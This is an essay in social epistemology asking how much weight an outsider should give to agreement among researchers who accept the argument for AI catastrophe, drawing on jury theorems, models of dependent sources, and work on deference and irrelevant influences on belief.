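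An outsider can rarely observe a reader's detection rate, but may know how often the reader rejects arguments. Suppose again that 100 of 600 arguments are flawed, and that the reader is known to reject only one argument in fifty, or 12 of the 600. Even if all 12 are flawed, the reader accepts the other 88 flawed arguments, so the detection rate is at most 12%. The reader's agreement can therefore raise the outsider's confidence that an argument is sound from 83% to at most 85%, however able or careful the reader is.

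By contrast, a severe critic might reject 90% of flawed arguments and 40% of sound ones. She would reject 290 of the 600 arguments, 200 of them wrongly. But of the 310 she accepts, 300 would be sound, so her agreement raises the outsider's confidence to about 97%, slightly more than the fully independent person's agreement does. Her disagreement is much weaker evidence and lowers the outsider's confidence only to 69%.

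Dellsén, in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, applies similar reasoning to groups. He thinks that when experts agree on one theory but disagree about others in their field, the disagreement gives laypeople a reason to trust the agreement. Experts who agree on an unjustified theory probably have a low standard for agreeing, so we should expect them to agree on other theories too. If they often disagree, their standard is probably higher. He points out that this assumes disagreement on the other theories is more likely when the agreed theory is justified than when it isn't.

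He also restricts the argument to theories within one field. Physicists' disagreement about whether God exists is no reason to trust them about physics. A researcher who rejects many philosophical arguments about consciousness may still accept every argument she meets about AI risk. An outsider judging how much her agreement with Carlsmith is worth would want to know how she has treated other arguments about AI, preferably including some by authors she respects.

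Besides frequent rejection, the outsider needs some evidence that the rejected arguments were worse than the accepted ones, since a reader who rejects arguments at random is still a non-discriminating reflector. Dellsén's groups have the same problem, because experts can disagree out of rivalry or confusion as well as from high standards.

### People who make different mistakes

Barnett shows that some dependent people provide more evidence when they agree than equally reliable independent people would. Full independence is therefore not the best that a second opinion can offer, and some cases of dependence fall outside the range between copying and full independence.

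Barnett's extreme example is a pair of contrarian students, Beth and Chad, who are each right five times in six but look for chances to disagree with each other. In a typical set of six questions, they are both right on four, only Beth is right on one, and only Chad is right on one. They are never both wrong, so an outsider who knows this can be certain of any answer they agree on. Two independent students with the same record would both be wrong once in 36 questions. Barnett calls Beth and Chad's dependence *perverse* because they agree less often than independent people of the same ability would.

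He accepts that nobody is likely to meet a pair whose agreement guarantees the truth, but milder cases are more realistic. If Beth and Chad have complementary skills, so that they almost never make mistakes in the same area, they will seldom agree on a wrong answer. Their agreement should then raise an outsider's confidence to between 96% and 100%.

So a checker's general ability matters less than their ability to find the kind of mistake the author tends to make. Suppose 80% of the flaws in a philosopher's arguments about AI concern how engineers build AI systems, and the other 20% concern the logic. An engineer catches 90% of the engineering flaws and 10% of the logical ones. A second philosopher has the opposite strengths. If neither ever rejects a sound argument, the engineer detects 74% of the author's flawed arguments and the second philosopher detects 26%. If an outsider again starts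 at 83% confidence, the engineer's agreement raises it to 95%, and the second philosopher's raises it to 87%.

These proportions are invented, and the order would reverse if most of the author's flaws were logical. The case for AI catastrophe rests on premises about engineering, commercial incentives and how governments respond to warnings, and few people can judge all three well. An outsider should therefore ask where a source is most likely to be wrong, and whether a checker knows that area better than the source does. A reader who learned the subject from the source may know least about the areas where the source is weak.

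### When nobody knows the rates

A teacher with the answer key to an exam can count how many of Beth's mistakes Chad caught, but contested questions have no answer key. Barnett acknowledges that people's reliability on politics, philosophy or religion may be "quite difficult, if not impossible, to settle", and he assumes equal reliability in "Moved by Argument" so that he can say something definite about the case. The argument for AI catastrophe poses the same difficulty, because people who study it disagree about which versions are flawed.

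An outsider can estimate the value of a check without first settling how reliable the source is, because the likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the starting odds. People who disagree sharply about the argument can therefore still agree on how much a check adds. If a checker's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 2, someone who began 83% confident in the argument should move to 91%, and a sceptic who began at 10% should move to 18%.

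For a single checker, the outsider can also use an average catch rate. Suppose the checker is equally likely to be someone who catches 10% of flawed arguments or someone who catches 90%, and never rejects a sound one. The probability that she accepts a flawed argument is then 50%, so her agreement is worth as much as that of a checker known to catch half. For several checkers, the average alone isn't enough, because their unknown rates may be high or low together.

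But the outsider still needs some basis for the average, and people's opinions of the argument can easily bias their estimates. Someone who thinks the AI catastrophe case is sound will tend to think the twenty careful readers who accepted it are discerning, while someone who thinks it is flawed will conclude that they have low detection rates. If either then uses that estimate to decide how much the twenty acceptances are worth, the reasoning is circular. Barnett's rule that the estimate must not use the agreement itself excludes this. The best evidence would be how well people find mistakes in work where someone else already knows what the mistakes are, though an outsider would still have to judge whether they check arguments about AI equally well.

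## Do more checkers keep adding evidence?

If twenty endorsements were conditionally independent and each doubled the odds, together they would multiply the odds by about a million. That is hard to believe when all twenty come from readers of the same text.

Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, the best-known theorem about group judgment, has the same implausible consequence. It concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, where each member is more likely than not to be right and the votes are conditionally independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. If each member is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

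### When everyone has the same evidence

*A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) describes how a single clue could fool every juror. The wind might blow an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime, and the jurors might see no way it could have got there unless that person was present. Condorcet's theorem implies that a large enough jury would avoid this mistake, but Dietrich and List answer that this would be true only if each new juror brought separate evidence, for example by viewing the scene from a different angle. Jurors in a courtroom all hear the same evidence, and adding jurors does not add to it. Dietrich and List think that many expert panels are in the same position.

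In their model, the truth affects which evidence turns up, and it affects the jurors' votes only through that evidence. The votes are therefore independent once we fix the evidence, but not if we fix only the truth. Suppose we know that a defendant is guilty and learn that the first ten jurors voted to acquit. We would infer that the evidence is badly misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too. Under Condorcet's assumption, the first ten votes would not change how we expect the eleventh juror to vote.

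Dietrich and List then imagine an ideal observer, who doesn't know the truth but interprets the evidence as well as anyone could. They assume that each juror is more likely than not to vote as this observer would. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to match the ideal observer. But its chance of being right approaches only the probability that the ideal observer would reach the truth from the evidence, because adding jurors corrects for individual misreadings but not for misleading evidence.

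A jury can reach this ceiling quickly, as an invented example shows. Suppose a defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, the evidence points the right way nine times in ten, and each juror reads it correctly 70% of the time. One vote for guilt raises the probability of guilt to 66%. Three unanimous votes raise it to 84% and ten raise it to 90%, where it stays however many more jurors agree. Ten jurors with separate evidence, each right 66% of the time, would raise it to 99.9%. If the court convicts only above 95%, the jury with shared evidence can never justify a conviction. Dietrich and List remark that in such a case even a unanimous jury of ten million would not be enough. In a very large jury, a 70% vote for guilt would be as strong evidence as a unanimous one, because 70% is the share we should expect if the evidence points to guilt.

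Twenty readers of Carlsmith's report resemble this jury. Their agreement can make an outsider nearly certain that Carlsmith's reasons, together with the facts about AI that all the readers know, support his conclusion. But it cannot raise the outsider's confidence in that conclusion above the probability that those reasons and facts point to the truth. This limit can apply even if the readers did not all read the same pages. In a 2002 version of the model, Dietrich and List define the body of evidence as everything available to the group, even if each juror notices only part of it, and they allow it to include the jurors' discussions. An engineer who accepted the argument partly because of unpublished test results would add evidence from outside that shared body, and could raise the limit.

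However, learning from a common source does not always make people's opinions dependent. The philosopher David Estlund argued in 1994 that opinion leaders do not easily rule out the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires, and that deferring to them can make a group more accurate. The required independence is statistical, so people can influence one another without violating it. Suppose a follower accepts 80% of a leader's true claims and rejects 80% of the leader's false ones. The follower is right 80% of the time whether the leader is right or wrong, so their opinions are conditionally independent, even though the follower heard every claim from the leader. If the follower would have been right only 60% of the time without the leader's reasons, the leader has made the follower more accurate without making their opinions dependent.

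Dietrich and List place Estlund's paper among earlier work on opinion leaders and observe that, in models of this kind of influence, a group usually still approaches Condorcet's limit, only at a different speed, as long as the votes are not too highly correlated. But the conditions for independence in the example are demanding. The follower must be as good at rejecting the leader's false claims as at accepting the true ones, which is unlikely for anyone inclined to trust the leader. If there are twenty followers, their mistakes about any one false claim must also be unrelated.

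In 2013 Dietrich and the political philosopher Kai Spiekermann extended the analysis from shared evidence to all the common causes of people's opinions. A common cause might be a persuasive teacher or a fashionable way of framing a question, neither of which is evidence for the answer. They hold all the common causes fixed and ask how reliable people are in those circumstances. Large groups then tend to do better than small ones but remain fallible, because some circumstances lead most people to the wrong answer. In a later handbook chapter, also called *Jury Theorems*, they call the basic form of the independence assumption "highly problematic".

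Suppose each reader has a 70% chance of being right in four out of five circumstances, and a 30% chance in the fifth. Overall, a single reader is right 62% of the time and a majority of eleven about 75%, but no majority, however large, is right more than 80% of the time. In the fifth circumstance, adding readers makes a correct verdict less likely, with the chance falling from 30% for one reader to 8% for a majority of eleven. Dietrich and List exclude this problem by assuming that every juror is more likely than not to interpret the evidence correctly. But people who learned a subject from the same few books may all misinterpret the evidence in the same way.

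### Flaws that nobody can see

A *shared blind spot* is a flaw that none of the checkers would notice, because they share training, standards or evidence. The following example and its numbers are invented to show how a blind spot limits the value of agreement.

An outsider thinks an argument is equally likely to be sound or flawed. Its conclusion has a 60% chance of being true if the argument is sound and a 10% chance if it is flawed, so the outsider starts with 35% confidence in the conclusion. A flawed argument has a 40% chance of containing a flaw that no checker can detect. Each checker has a 50% chance of catching any other flaw, independently of the other checkers, and never rejects a sound argument.

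Out of 100 flawed arguments, 70 would get past one checker: the 40 with invisible flaws, and half of the other 60. Three checkers would between them let through the same 40, plus an eighth of the 60, which makes 47.5. In general:

chance that a flawed argument gets past n checkers = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5ⁿ

As checkers are added, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first stays at 0.4. Every checker would accept a sound argument, so the likelihood ratio of their unanimous agreement is 1 divided by the chance that they would all accept an unsound one. That chance is at least 0.4, so the ratio cannot exceed 2.5.

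| Checkers who all agree | Flawed arguments that get past them | Confidence that the argument is sound | Confidence in the conclusion | The same with no blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 70% | 59% | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 47.5% | 68% | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 40.1% | 71% | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| No limit | 40% | 71% | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The last column assumes that each checker catches half of all flaws. Confidence still levels off at 0.60, because even a sound argument makes the conclusion only 60% likely. With the blind spot, it levels off at 0.46, and most of the increase comes from the first three checkers.

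An outsider who knows exactly how good each checker is can still be far too confident in an argument if she wrongly treats the checkers as conditionally independent. Each checker in the example rejects 30% of flawed arguments. With this figure, she would get the right answer for one checker. After ten had accepted the argument, she would be 97% confident that it is sound, when she should be 71% confident.

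Flaws that are hard to see slow the growth of confidence but don't stop it, as invisible flaws do. Suppose that half of all flawed arguments have an easy flaw, which each checker catches 90% of the time, and half have a hard one, which each catches 10% of the time. One checker's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 2, because each checker catches half of all flaws on average. Ten agreeing checkers have a ratio of only about 6, compared with 1,024 if each had an independent 50% chance of catching any flaw. But the ratio keeps growing, and fifty checkers would bring it to almost 400. With only a few checkers, an outsider may be unable to tell whether the growth has slowed or stopped.

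One group of people may all miss a flaw that is obvious to another group. Thorstad points out a gap in the AI catastrophe case between finding power useful and seizing it. If readers who learned the case from the same texts had all missed this gap, adding more such readers would not have helped, but one reader with a different background could have found it. Checkers can't easily estimate how many flaws they all miss, since they can list only the ones they see. Experiments with planted errors can help, because the experimenters know which errors everyone missed.

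### How many separate opinions is a group worth?

In 1985 the decision analysts Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler derived a formula that converts a number of dependent sources into an equivalent number of independent ones. It applies to sources that estimate a quantity, such as a date or a percentage, and are all equally accurate:

effective number of sources = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of sources, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two sources' errors. ρ is 0 if one source's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if all sources make exactly the same error.

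We can think of ρ as the share of the error that comes from a common cause. Suppose a hundred forecasters each estimate the year in which some event will happen. Statisticians measure the size of errors by their *variance*, the average of their squares. If each forecaster is typically wrong by ten years, the variance is 100. If 20 of this comes from a textbook they all read and 80 from slips of their own, ρ is 0.2. Averaging the hundred forecasts reduces the variance from their own slips from 80 to 0.8, because slips in different directions cancel out. The 20 from the textbook remains, so the average forecast has a variance of 20.8. About 4.8 independent forecasters (100 divided by 20.8) would achieve the same variance, which matches the formula.

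With the same correlation of 0.2, ten forecasters are worth 3.6 independent ones and twenty are worth 4.2, and adding more can never bring the total above five. For any positive ρ, the limit is 1/ρ, so it is 20 if ρ is 0.05 and 2 if ρ is 0.5. If ρ is negative, as it would be for people like Barnett's contrarian students, two sources are worth more than two independent ones.

The formula would suit a survey of people's probability estimates for an AI catastrophe better than a list of people who accept an argument, but a similar limit applies to acceptance. In the blind-spot example, an unlimited number of checkers provides more evidence than two independent checkers of the same ability, but less than three.

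Clemen and Winkler's formula also assumes that every pair of sources is equally correlated, whereas people who study a contested subject often form camps. Dellsén, in *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*, imagines a community in which only two people make up their own minds, and they disagree. Half of the others copy one and half copy the other. The community is evenly split but contains only two independent opinions. A lively dispute about AI risk therefore doesn't by itself show that people on each side thought the question through for themselves.

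A group limited to the equivalent of five independent opinions would still be far more informative than one of its members. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* (2022) uses jury theorems to estimate how much dependence among philosophers is compatible with a reliable majority. If the dependence is moderate, even the lower bound on the group's accuracy exceeds its average member's accuracy. So an outsider can reasonably prefer the majority's view to that of a randomly chosen member. But the size of the majority may provide little further evidence. With ρ at 0.2, going from one source to twenty adds the equivalent of about three independent opinions, and going from twenty to a hundred adds less than one.

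### Evidence, conversation and background

A correlation doesn't show why people agree. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, consider two doctors who give a patient the same diagnosis. The doctors may have used the same test results (shared evidence), talked to each other (direct dependence) or had similar training (shared background). Pilditch and colleagues point out that all three can produce the same correlation in the cases we observe but different results in new cases. If a faulty blood test misled both doctors, a second test could correct them, but if their medical school taught them to misread such tests, they would misread the second one too.

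In their main example of shared evidence, two friends, Alex and Jessie, each say that there will be a storm tomorrow. We start out 50% confident of a storm. A weather forecast is right 80% of the time, and the friends sometimes misreport what they heard. Alex's report raises our confidence to 68%. Jessie's report then raises it to 82% if she heard a different forecast, but only to 76% if she heard the same one. Her report still adds evidence when they heard the same forecast, because it makes us surer of what that forecast was. On the same assumptions, a third friend who heard that forecast would raise our confidence to 79%, and no number of such friends could raise it above Dietrich and List's ceiling, which here is the forecast's 80% reliability.

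But dependence does not always weaken evidence. Pilditch and colleagues describe work by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann on whether to repeat a test with one instrument or use a second. Positive results from two instruments usually provide stronger support. But if we aren't sure that an instrument works at all, repeated positive results from it also suggest that it is producing more than noise, and this can outweigh the benefit of using a second instrument. The same could be true of readers from one school of thought. If an outsider suspected that they accept and reject arguments almost at random, consistent verdicts from several of them would count against that suspicion, though the consistency might still come from a shared bias.

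According to Pilditch and colleagues, laypeople tend to overlook the redundancy in shared evidence but seem to judge the effect of shared backgrounds more accurately. Among people who endorse the AI catastrophe case, all three kinds of dependence may be present, and an outsider would need to address each separately. New experiments could correct an error in shared evidence. Asking readers to write down their verdicts before they discuss the argument would limit the effect of conversation. A common background is harder to remove, and it may be best to consult people who trained elsewhere.

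One way to try to calculate the combined effect is with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows show which things directly influence which others, and each thing has a table of probabilities. Dietrich and List's model is a simple example. But Pilditch and colleagues argue that these networks, in their present form, can't handle opinions that spread through a community. Some obstacles are practical. An outsider rarely knows who has talked to whom, and exact calculations become infeasible as the number of people grows. The diagrams also don't allow loops, even though two people who talk can influence each other.

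Pilditch and colleagues think a more basic obstacle would remain even in a tiny group with no loops. Suppose we hear only from Danny, who has talked to Alex and Jessie. To include Danny in the network, we must specify how likely he is to predict a storm after each combination of their reports. Pilditch and colleagues set this at 70% if both friends predict a storm, 50% if they disagree, and 30% if neither does. Danny's prediction then gives us the same confidence in a storm, about 57%, whether Alex and Jessie heard the same forecast or different ones. Pilditch and colleagues conclude that the network reflects the friends' dependence only if we build its effect into Danny's probabilities ourselves, when we wanted to use the network to calculate that effect.

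This conclusion is too strong as they state it. The two cases come out the same because the percentages they chose rise in equal steps with the number of friends who predict a storm. If Danny predicted a storm only when both friends did, his word would raise our confidence to 76% if they had heard the same forecast and 82% if they had heard different ones, exactly as if we had heard both friends' predictions ourselves. But a version of the problem remains. Danny's table describes how he responds to the reports he hears, and we can't work out from the network how he responds, or how he should respond if he doesn't know whether his friends heard the same forecast. An outsider who hears that a respected researcher finds the AI catastrophe case convincing usually doesn't know how much of that judgment came from colleagues, or how the researcher allowed for what those colleagues had in common.

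Pilditch and colleagues suggest that people can reduce the problem by passing on details. If three neighbours each report that someone saw a bear, we may count three sightings, but if each says that John saw it on Tuesday at ten in the evening, we know to count one. Researchers can similarly help outsiders avoid counting the same reasons several times by naming the text they read, the premises they examined and the people they discussed the argument with.

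### What thinking for oneself adds

In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén offers a proof that agreement among more autonomous experts is more reliable, all else being equal. He measures a group's dependence as the probability that all its members accept a hypothesis, divided by the product of their individual probabilities of accepting it. The result is 1 if the members are independent and more than 1 if they tend to accept hypotheses together.

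He then compares a more dependent group of experts with a less dependent one. He assumes that each expert in one group has a counterpart in the other who is equally likely to accept the hypothesis, and that the two groups are equally likely to agree on the hypothesis if it is true. Since the more dependent group agrees more often overall, all of its extra agreement must be on falsehoods, which makes its consensus less reliable.

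Suppose two pairs of experts each examine 50 true hypotheses and 50 false ones, and every expert accepts 33 of the true ones and 12 of the false ones. In the dependent pair, both experts accept 30 true hypotheses and 10 false ones, so when both accept a hypothesis, they are right 75% of the time. On Dellsén's assumptions, both experts in the more autonomous pair must also accept 30 true hypotheses, but fewer false ones. If both accept 4 false ones, they are right 88% of the time when both accept.

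A critic objected in 2024 that the conclusion depends entirely on the assumption about true hypotheses. The definition of dependence doesn't determine whether a dependent group's extra agreement is on truths or on falsehoods. Suppose the autonomous pair instead agree on the same 10 false hypotheses as the dependent pair, but on only 24 true ones. They still accept 34 hypotheses together, and each expert is still as accurate, but their consensus is now right only 71% of the time, below the dependent pair's 75%.

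The objection succeeds. Dellsén defends the assumption as a way to ensure that neither group knows more than the other, but in this example the result is reversed even though every expert is equally accurate. People who influence one another could also agree on more truths. One expert may know a fact that lets a colleague rule out an alternative, so that both accept a true hypothesis that neither would have accepted alone. Dellsén shows that he can use a looser assumption, which allows the dependent group to be somewhat better at agreeing on truths. But if each expert is as likely as their counterpart to accept the hypothesis, the looser assumption is mathematically equivalent to the conclusion he wants to prove.

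The critic still thinks autonomy is valuable in practice, because it brings different critical viewpoints to a hypothesis. When an expert follows a colleague, the group loses any objections her own skills and knowledge would have suggested. It then examines the hypothesis from fewer angles and is more likely to accept it by mistake. On this view, ten experts with identical training and knowledge who each decide alone would do little more than repeat the same check ten times.

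This explanation also fits Dellsén's main example better. *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves* asks why laypeople should trust the 97% consensus among climate scientists that human activity is warming the planet. Dellsén argues that if thousands of climate scientists had accepted the theory purely on the word of a few powerful colleagues, their agreement would add nothing to the word of those few. He thinks most of them evaluate the theory for themselves, so they would be very unlikely to reach a consensus on it if it were false. But he also mentions that they more often use different evidence from their peers than the same evidence, and sometimes different types of evidence. His conclusion depends on this variety. If they had all evaluated the same temperature record for themselves, their agreement could not have ruled out that the record was misleading.

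People who re-derive the AI catastrophe case from the same text think for themselves, but they may bring little variety. In the blind-spot example, ten agreeing checkers raised confidence in the conclusion from 0.35 to 0.46, and an eleventh with the same training would add almost nothing. Suppose instead that the eleventh comes from another field, misses every flaw the others can see, catches half of the flaws they can't, and never rejects a sound argument. Her agreement would raise confidence from 0.46 to 0.52. She rejects only 20% of flawed arguments, while each of the others rejects 30%, so an outsider who chose checkers by their overall detection rate would have passed her over.

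## Can a researcher judge an argument free of the influence that taught it?

An outsider who has not examined the AI catastrophe argument has to estimate how strongly a checker's acceptance supports it. A researcher who has re-derived the argument can examine the premises herself, but she has to decide how far to trust her own judgement, because she learned the subject from the author whose argument she is judging.

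Goldman distinguishes two kinds of justification for accepting an argument's conclusion. A hearer has *direct argumentative justification* when she is justified in believing the premises and in believing that they strongly support the conclusion. She has *indirect argumentative justification* when she reasons from the arguer's performance, for example by inferring from his answering every objection that he probably knows more than his opponent and so is probably right. A reader who re-derives Carlsmith's argument is trying to replace indirect justification with direct justification.

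A researcher's reasons for believing an argument affect how she should respond to new information. Suppose she learns that an author she admires misread his sources in unrelated work. If her belief rested on how well he argued, she should lose much of her confidence, but if she assessed each premise on her own evidence, she can keep most of it. Or suppose engineers find a cheap way to control an AI system's objectives. With direct justification, she knows which premise to be less confident in, whereas if she relied on the author's performance, she has to wait and see how he responds.

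Few readers can complete the replacement. Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if it belongs to the experts' field and a novice can't tell from personal knowledge whether it is true. Some use vocabulary the novice doesn't understand, but others are clear to her and she still can't assess them. Carlsmith's third premise, that systems which avoid seeking power in unintended ways are much harder to build, is like this for most people. A reader who finds the sentence clear may believe she has assessed it when she has only understood it. Researchers have the same difficulty with premises outside their specialities, so their justification for the conclusion is likely to be direct for some premises and indirect for others.

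### When an argument makes its author irrelevant

Yudkowsky (2007) claims in *Argument Screens Off Authority* that someone who fully knows an argument learns very little more from the standing of the person who made it. He imagines that Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record, each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener reasonably believes Barry and doubts Charles. But if both then present full and equally good technical cases, and the references check out, Barry's advantage almost disappears.

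Yudkowsky explains this with a garden sprinkler. The sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and the pavement is slippery for nine-tenths of the time it runs. Someone who knows only that it is night should think a slippery pavement 9% likely. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is running should think it 90% likely, and learning that it is also night should change nothing. Night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler, so knowledge of the sprinkler *screens off* the night. In the same way, true claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, and experts tend to believe claims because they have seen those arguments. If that is the only connection between the truth and the expert's belief, then:

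P(claim is true | argument and expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument)

The equation holds only if the hearer can follow the technical steps, which are otherwise "just impressive noises", and knows everything the expert took into account. Yudkowsky grants that in practice nobody can entirely avoid relying on authority. A good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence, and judging a step may require intuitions that took thirty years to acquire. He would trust a statement about probability slightly more if it came from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than if it came from himself. A commenter under the post adds that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them.

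These exceptions are small in mathematics, where a reader can check each line, but much larger in forecasts about AI. Carlsmith gives reasons for and against his third premise, but no calculation leads from those reasons to his estimate of 40%, so a reader can understand all of them and still not know why the estimate is 40% rather than 20% or 60%.

How much the author's standing should then count depends on how accurate his unexplained judgements are. Suppose the written reasons leave a reader 50% confident in a premise. If the author's hunches on such evenly balanced questions are right 70% of the time, learning that he believes the premise should move her to 70%. If they are right half the time, she should stay at 50%. Jaynes worked in a subject where others could check his results, but nobody has a record of correct forecasts about whether AI will permanently disempower humanity. So although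 the argument doesn't fully screen off the author here, the reader has only a weak reason to defer to him, because his sense of how the reasons balance is as untested as hers.

A researcher who reads an argument closely can also misjudge it because counterevidence is missing. According to the forum post *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, it would have been unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s to be very confident in the early arguments for a fast take-off (a sudden leap from modest to overwhelming AI capabilities), because their proponents had not yet addressed many possible counterarguments. When other writers later published arguments for a slower take-off, a number of people became significantly more sympathetic to that view, though the post does not claim that a consensus formed. A reader in 2005 could have fully understood the published case for a fast take-off and still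 been overconfident. Deferring to its proponents would not have helped her, since they had not addressed those counterarguments either.

### Deferring without noticing

Even a reader who has the whole argument may be deferring to the person who made it. Suppose someone tells you that AI is a certain number of years away and gives technical reasons. A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a forum post about forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, warns that you may think the reasons changed your mind when you were really using them as "excuses to defer". The commenter also asks whether the speaker would have mentioned any counterarguments, and how you came to be talking to that speaker.

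Elsewhere in the discussion, the post's author defines deferring differently, as giving weight to what others believe, and how trustworthy they are, without engaging with their arguments. By this definition, a person who finds an argument persuasive and adopts it has not deferred. The author holds that people can and should use others' arguments in forming their own impressions.

That definition is sensible, but it doesn't answer the warning that people misjudge whether they have engaged with an argument or only admired it. The commenter offers no evidence that this mistake is as common as they suggest, and they later called the remark badly written and restated it as something that *might* happen. Another participant in the discussion shows that people can sometimes tell the difference. They read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning, in 2014 and 2015 and felt that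 his account of dangerous AI made sense, but they report that they were mostly deferring to him because they had noticed how much smarter he was on these subjects.

A researcher can test herself by changing a premise. If she lowered Carlsmith's third premise from 40% to 10% and left the others alone, the product of his six probabilities would fall from about 5% to about 1.3%. If she accepts a strong objection to that premise but remains as worried as before, she may have another argument for the conclusion. If she can't name one, her confidence probably came from the author. She could also ask whether she would have accepted an equally detailed argument from an unknown writer, though it is hard to imagine not knowing who wrote a text one has admired for years.

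### The sense of what is plausible

A researcher who passed these tests would be responding to the reasons. But she would still be judging which premises are likely and which objections are serious, and she may have learned how to do that from the same author. The screening-off equation doesn't account for where she learned it. It describes only what an argument shows about a claim to someone who can already tell how good the argument is.

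Kelly discussed the philosopher G. A. Cohen's case as a warning about counting how many people hold a view, but Cohen was worried about his own belief. According to Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2016), Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961 essentially because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later noticed that the two universities were split over the analytic/synthetic distinction, between truths of meaning and truths about the world, and concluded that in some sense he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford. This disturbed him, since having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction sound.

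Cohen could not settle the matter by going through the arguments again. He had already examined them, and so had the philosophers at Harvard. If Oxford had taught him to find the objections to the distinction weak, they would seem weak on a second reading too. He might catch a step he had misread or forgotten, but he would still be judging the arguments by the same sense of what is plausible.

A researcher who learned the AI catastrophe case from Bostrom may re-examine the claim that agents with almost any goal would seek power, and still find it natural. Someone who first learned about AI from an economist, as a product that firms test and correct, might read the same pages and find the claim strained. Likewise, a sceptic whose supervisors dismissed the subject may find the argument far-fetched for reasons that have little to do with its merits. Even Yudkowsky's demanding standard, that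 a person should be able to produce the argument unprompted, wouldn't remove this doubt, because an inherited sense of what is plausible could guide someone in producing the argument as well as in judging it.

### Elga on being lucky in one's teachers

Elga (2008) says in *Lucky to be rational* that such a discovery should lower a person's confidence only if it suggests that she has broken her own standards of reasoning. He fills in Cohen's story in two ways.

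In one example, Oxford and Harvard teach the same standards, but students at each accept arguments from their own university's leading scholars that they would fault in anyone else's work. A graduate who learns this should become less confident. Elga compares the graduate to a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, an oxygen shortage that can impair reasoning while leaving a person feeling clear-headed. She should trust the calculation much less, even if she did it flawlessly.

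In the other version, the two universities teach different standards, and the students apply them perfectly. Elga thinks the graduate then has no special reason to doubt himself. The graduate may worry that at least one university's standards must be wrong, and that he has no independent reason to think his own are right. But a sceptic could raise much the same worry about any coherent set of beliefs, since some such sets are unjustified and nobody has an independent reason to think theirs is not among them. Elga doesn't claim to know how to answer the sceptic, but he thinks any answer would also resolve the graduate's worry. In his view, learning about the influence therefore only makes an old problem more vivid.

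The hypoxia case applies to a researcher who admires the author she learned from. If she accepted the step from "power would be useful" to "the system would seize it" in Bostrom's book but would have questioned it in a stranger's paper, she has broken her own standards and should lower her confidence, even if the step is sound.

The other half of Elga's view oddly implies that the more completely an author shaped a researcher's standards, the less reason she has to worry, because she is less likely to have broken them. On this view, she must become more cautious if she accepted a doubtful step out of admiration for the author, but not if the author taught her to see nothing doubtful in it.

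Elga defends this by distinguishing judgements from appearances. If you learned that a coin toss last night had decided whether someone would put your brain in a vat and feed it false experiences, you could not simply conclude that you were lucky and escaped. You can step back from how things look and ask whether appearances are misleading, as drivers do with a wing mirror that makes cars seem further away. But you can't step back in this way from the judgement you reach after taking everything into account, because you have nothing further to judge it by. If it were never reasonable to trust such a judgement while believing that chance had shaped it, no reasonable person could discover that chance had shaped hers, which Elga thinks absurd.

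This is persuasive about a person's whole outlook, but a sense of what is plausible in AI concerns only one subject, and a researcher can use much else that she knows to examine it. She can check her feeling that a premise is likely by asking how often similar feelings, formed in the same way, have been right.

In *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation*, a reply to Elga, Schechter gives a reason why the researcher ought to ask about the influence: our own standards may require us to lower our confidence when we learn of an irrelevant influence. People's reliability about a subject is striking, and we normally count it against a theory if it treats something striking as an accident. Suppose you believe that God gave you your standards of reasoning. Learning that he had picked them by tossing coins would be more unsettling than learning that he had picked correct ones out of kindness. You would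 have no independent proof that they are correct in either case, but only his kindness would explain why you would be reliable.

A researcher can usually explain her skill at spotting invalid inferences by the years her teachers spent correcting her mistakes. If she got her sense of how advanced AI will behave from an author, she would find it harder to explain why his should have been accurate. Schechter concludes that in ordinary cases a person without such an explanation should become less confident. He makes a possible exception for the most fundamental rules of reasoning, which a person may be unable to rationally doubt, but views about AI are not among these.

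### Is the origin of a belief a separate problem?

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, separates the causes of a belief from the grounds for it. He believes that Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. That memory is both a cause of his belief and a reason to hold it, whereas Cohen's choice of university is only a cause. According to Vavova, White thinks that facts about such causes are not in themselves reasons for doubt, and that any doubt they seem to raise comes from other worries, above all disagreement. On this view, Cohen should be troubled because intelligent people at Harvard disagree with him about the analytic-synthetic distinction. White also considers a variation in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that any students it had would reject the distinction. White accepts that Cohen should still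 worry, but attributes this to disagreement as well.

On White's view, a researcher who learned the AI catastrophe case from one author can stop thinking about how she learned it and consider its critics. She should ask how well informed they are and whether she can answer them. This is useful advice, and she could start with Thorstad's objection to the inference that an AI would seize power because power would be useful to it.

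The influence that taught a researcher an argument may be a reason to doubt it even if no critics disagree. Vavova observes that people brainwashed by a dictator should distrust their beliefs even if nobody disagrees with them. She treats disagreement and irrelevant influence as evidence of mistakes, but often of different kinds. When two people get different answers to a sum, one of them has probably miscalculated. Evidence of an irrelevant influence more often suggests a systematic bias, which would affect many of a person's judgements on the subject.

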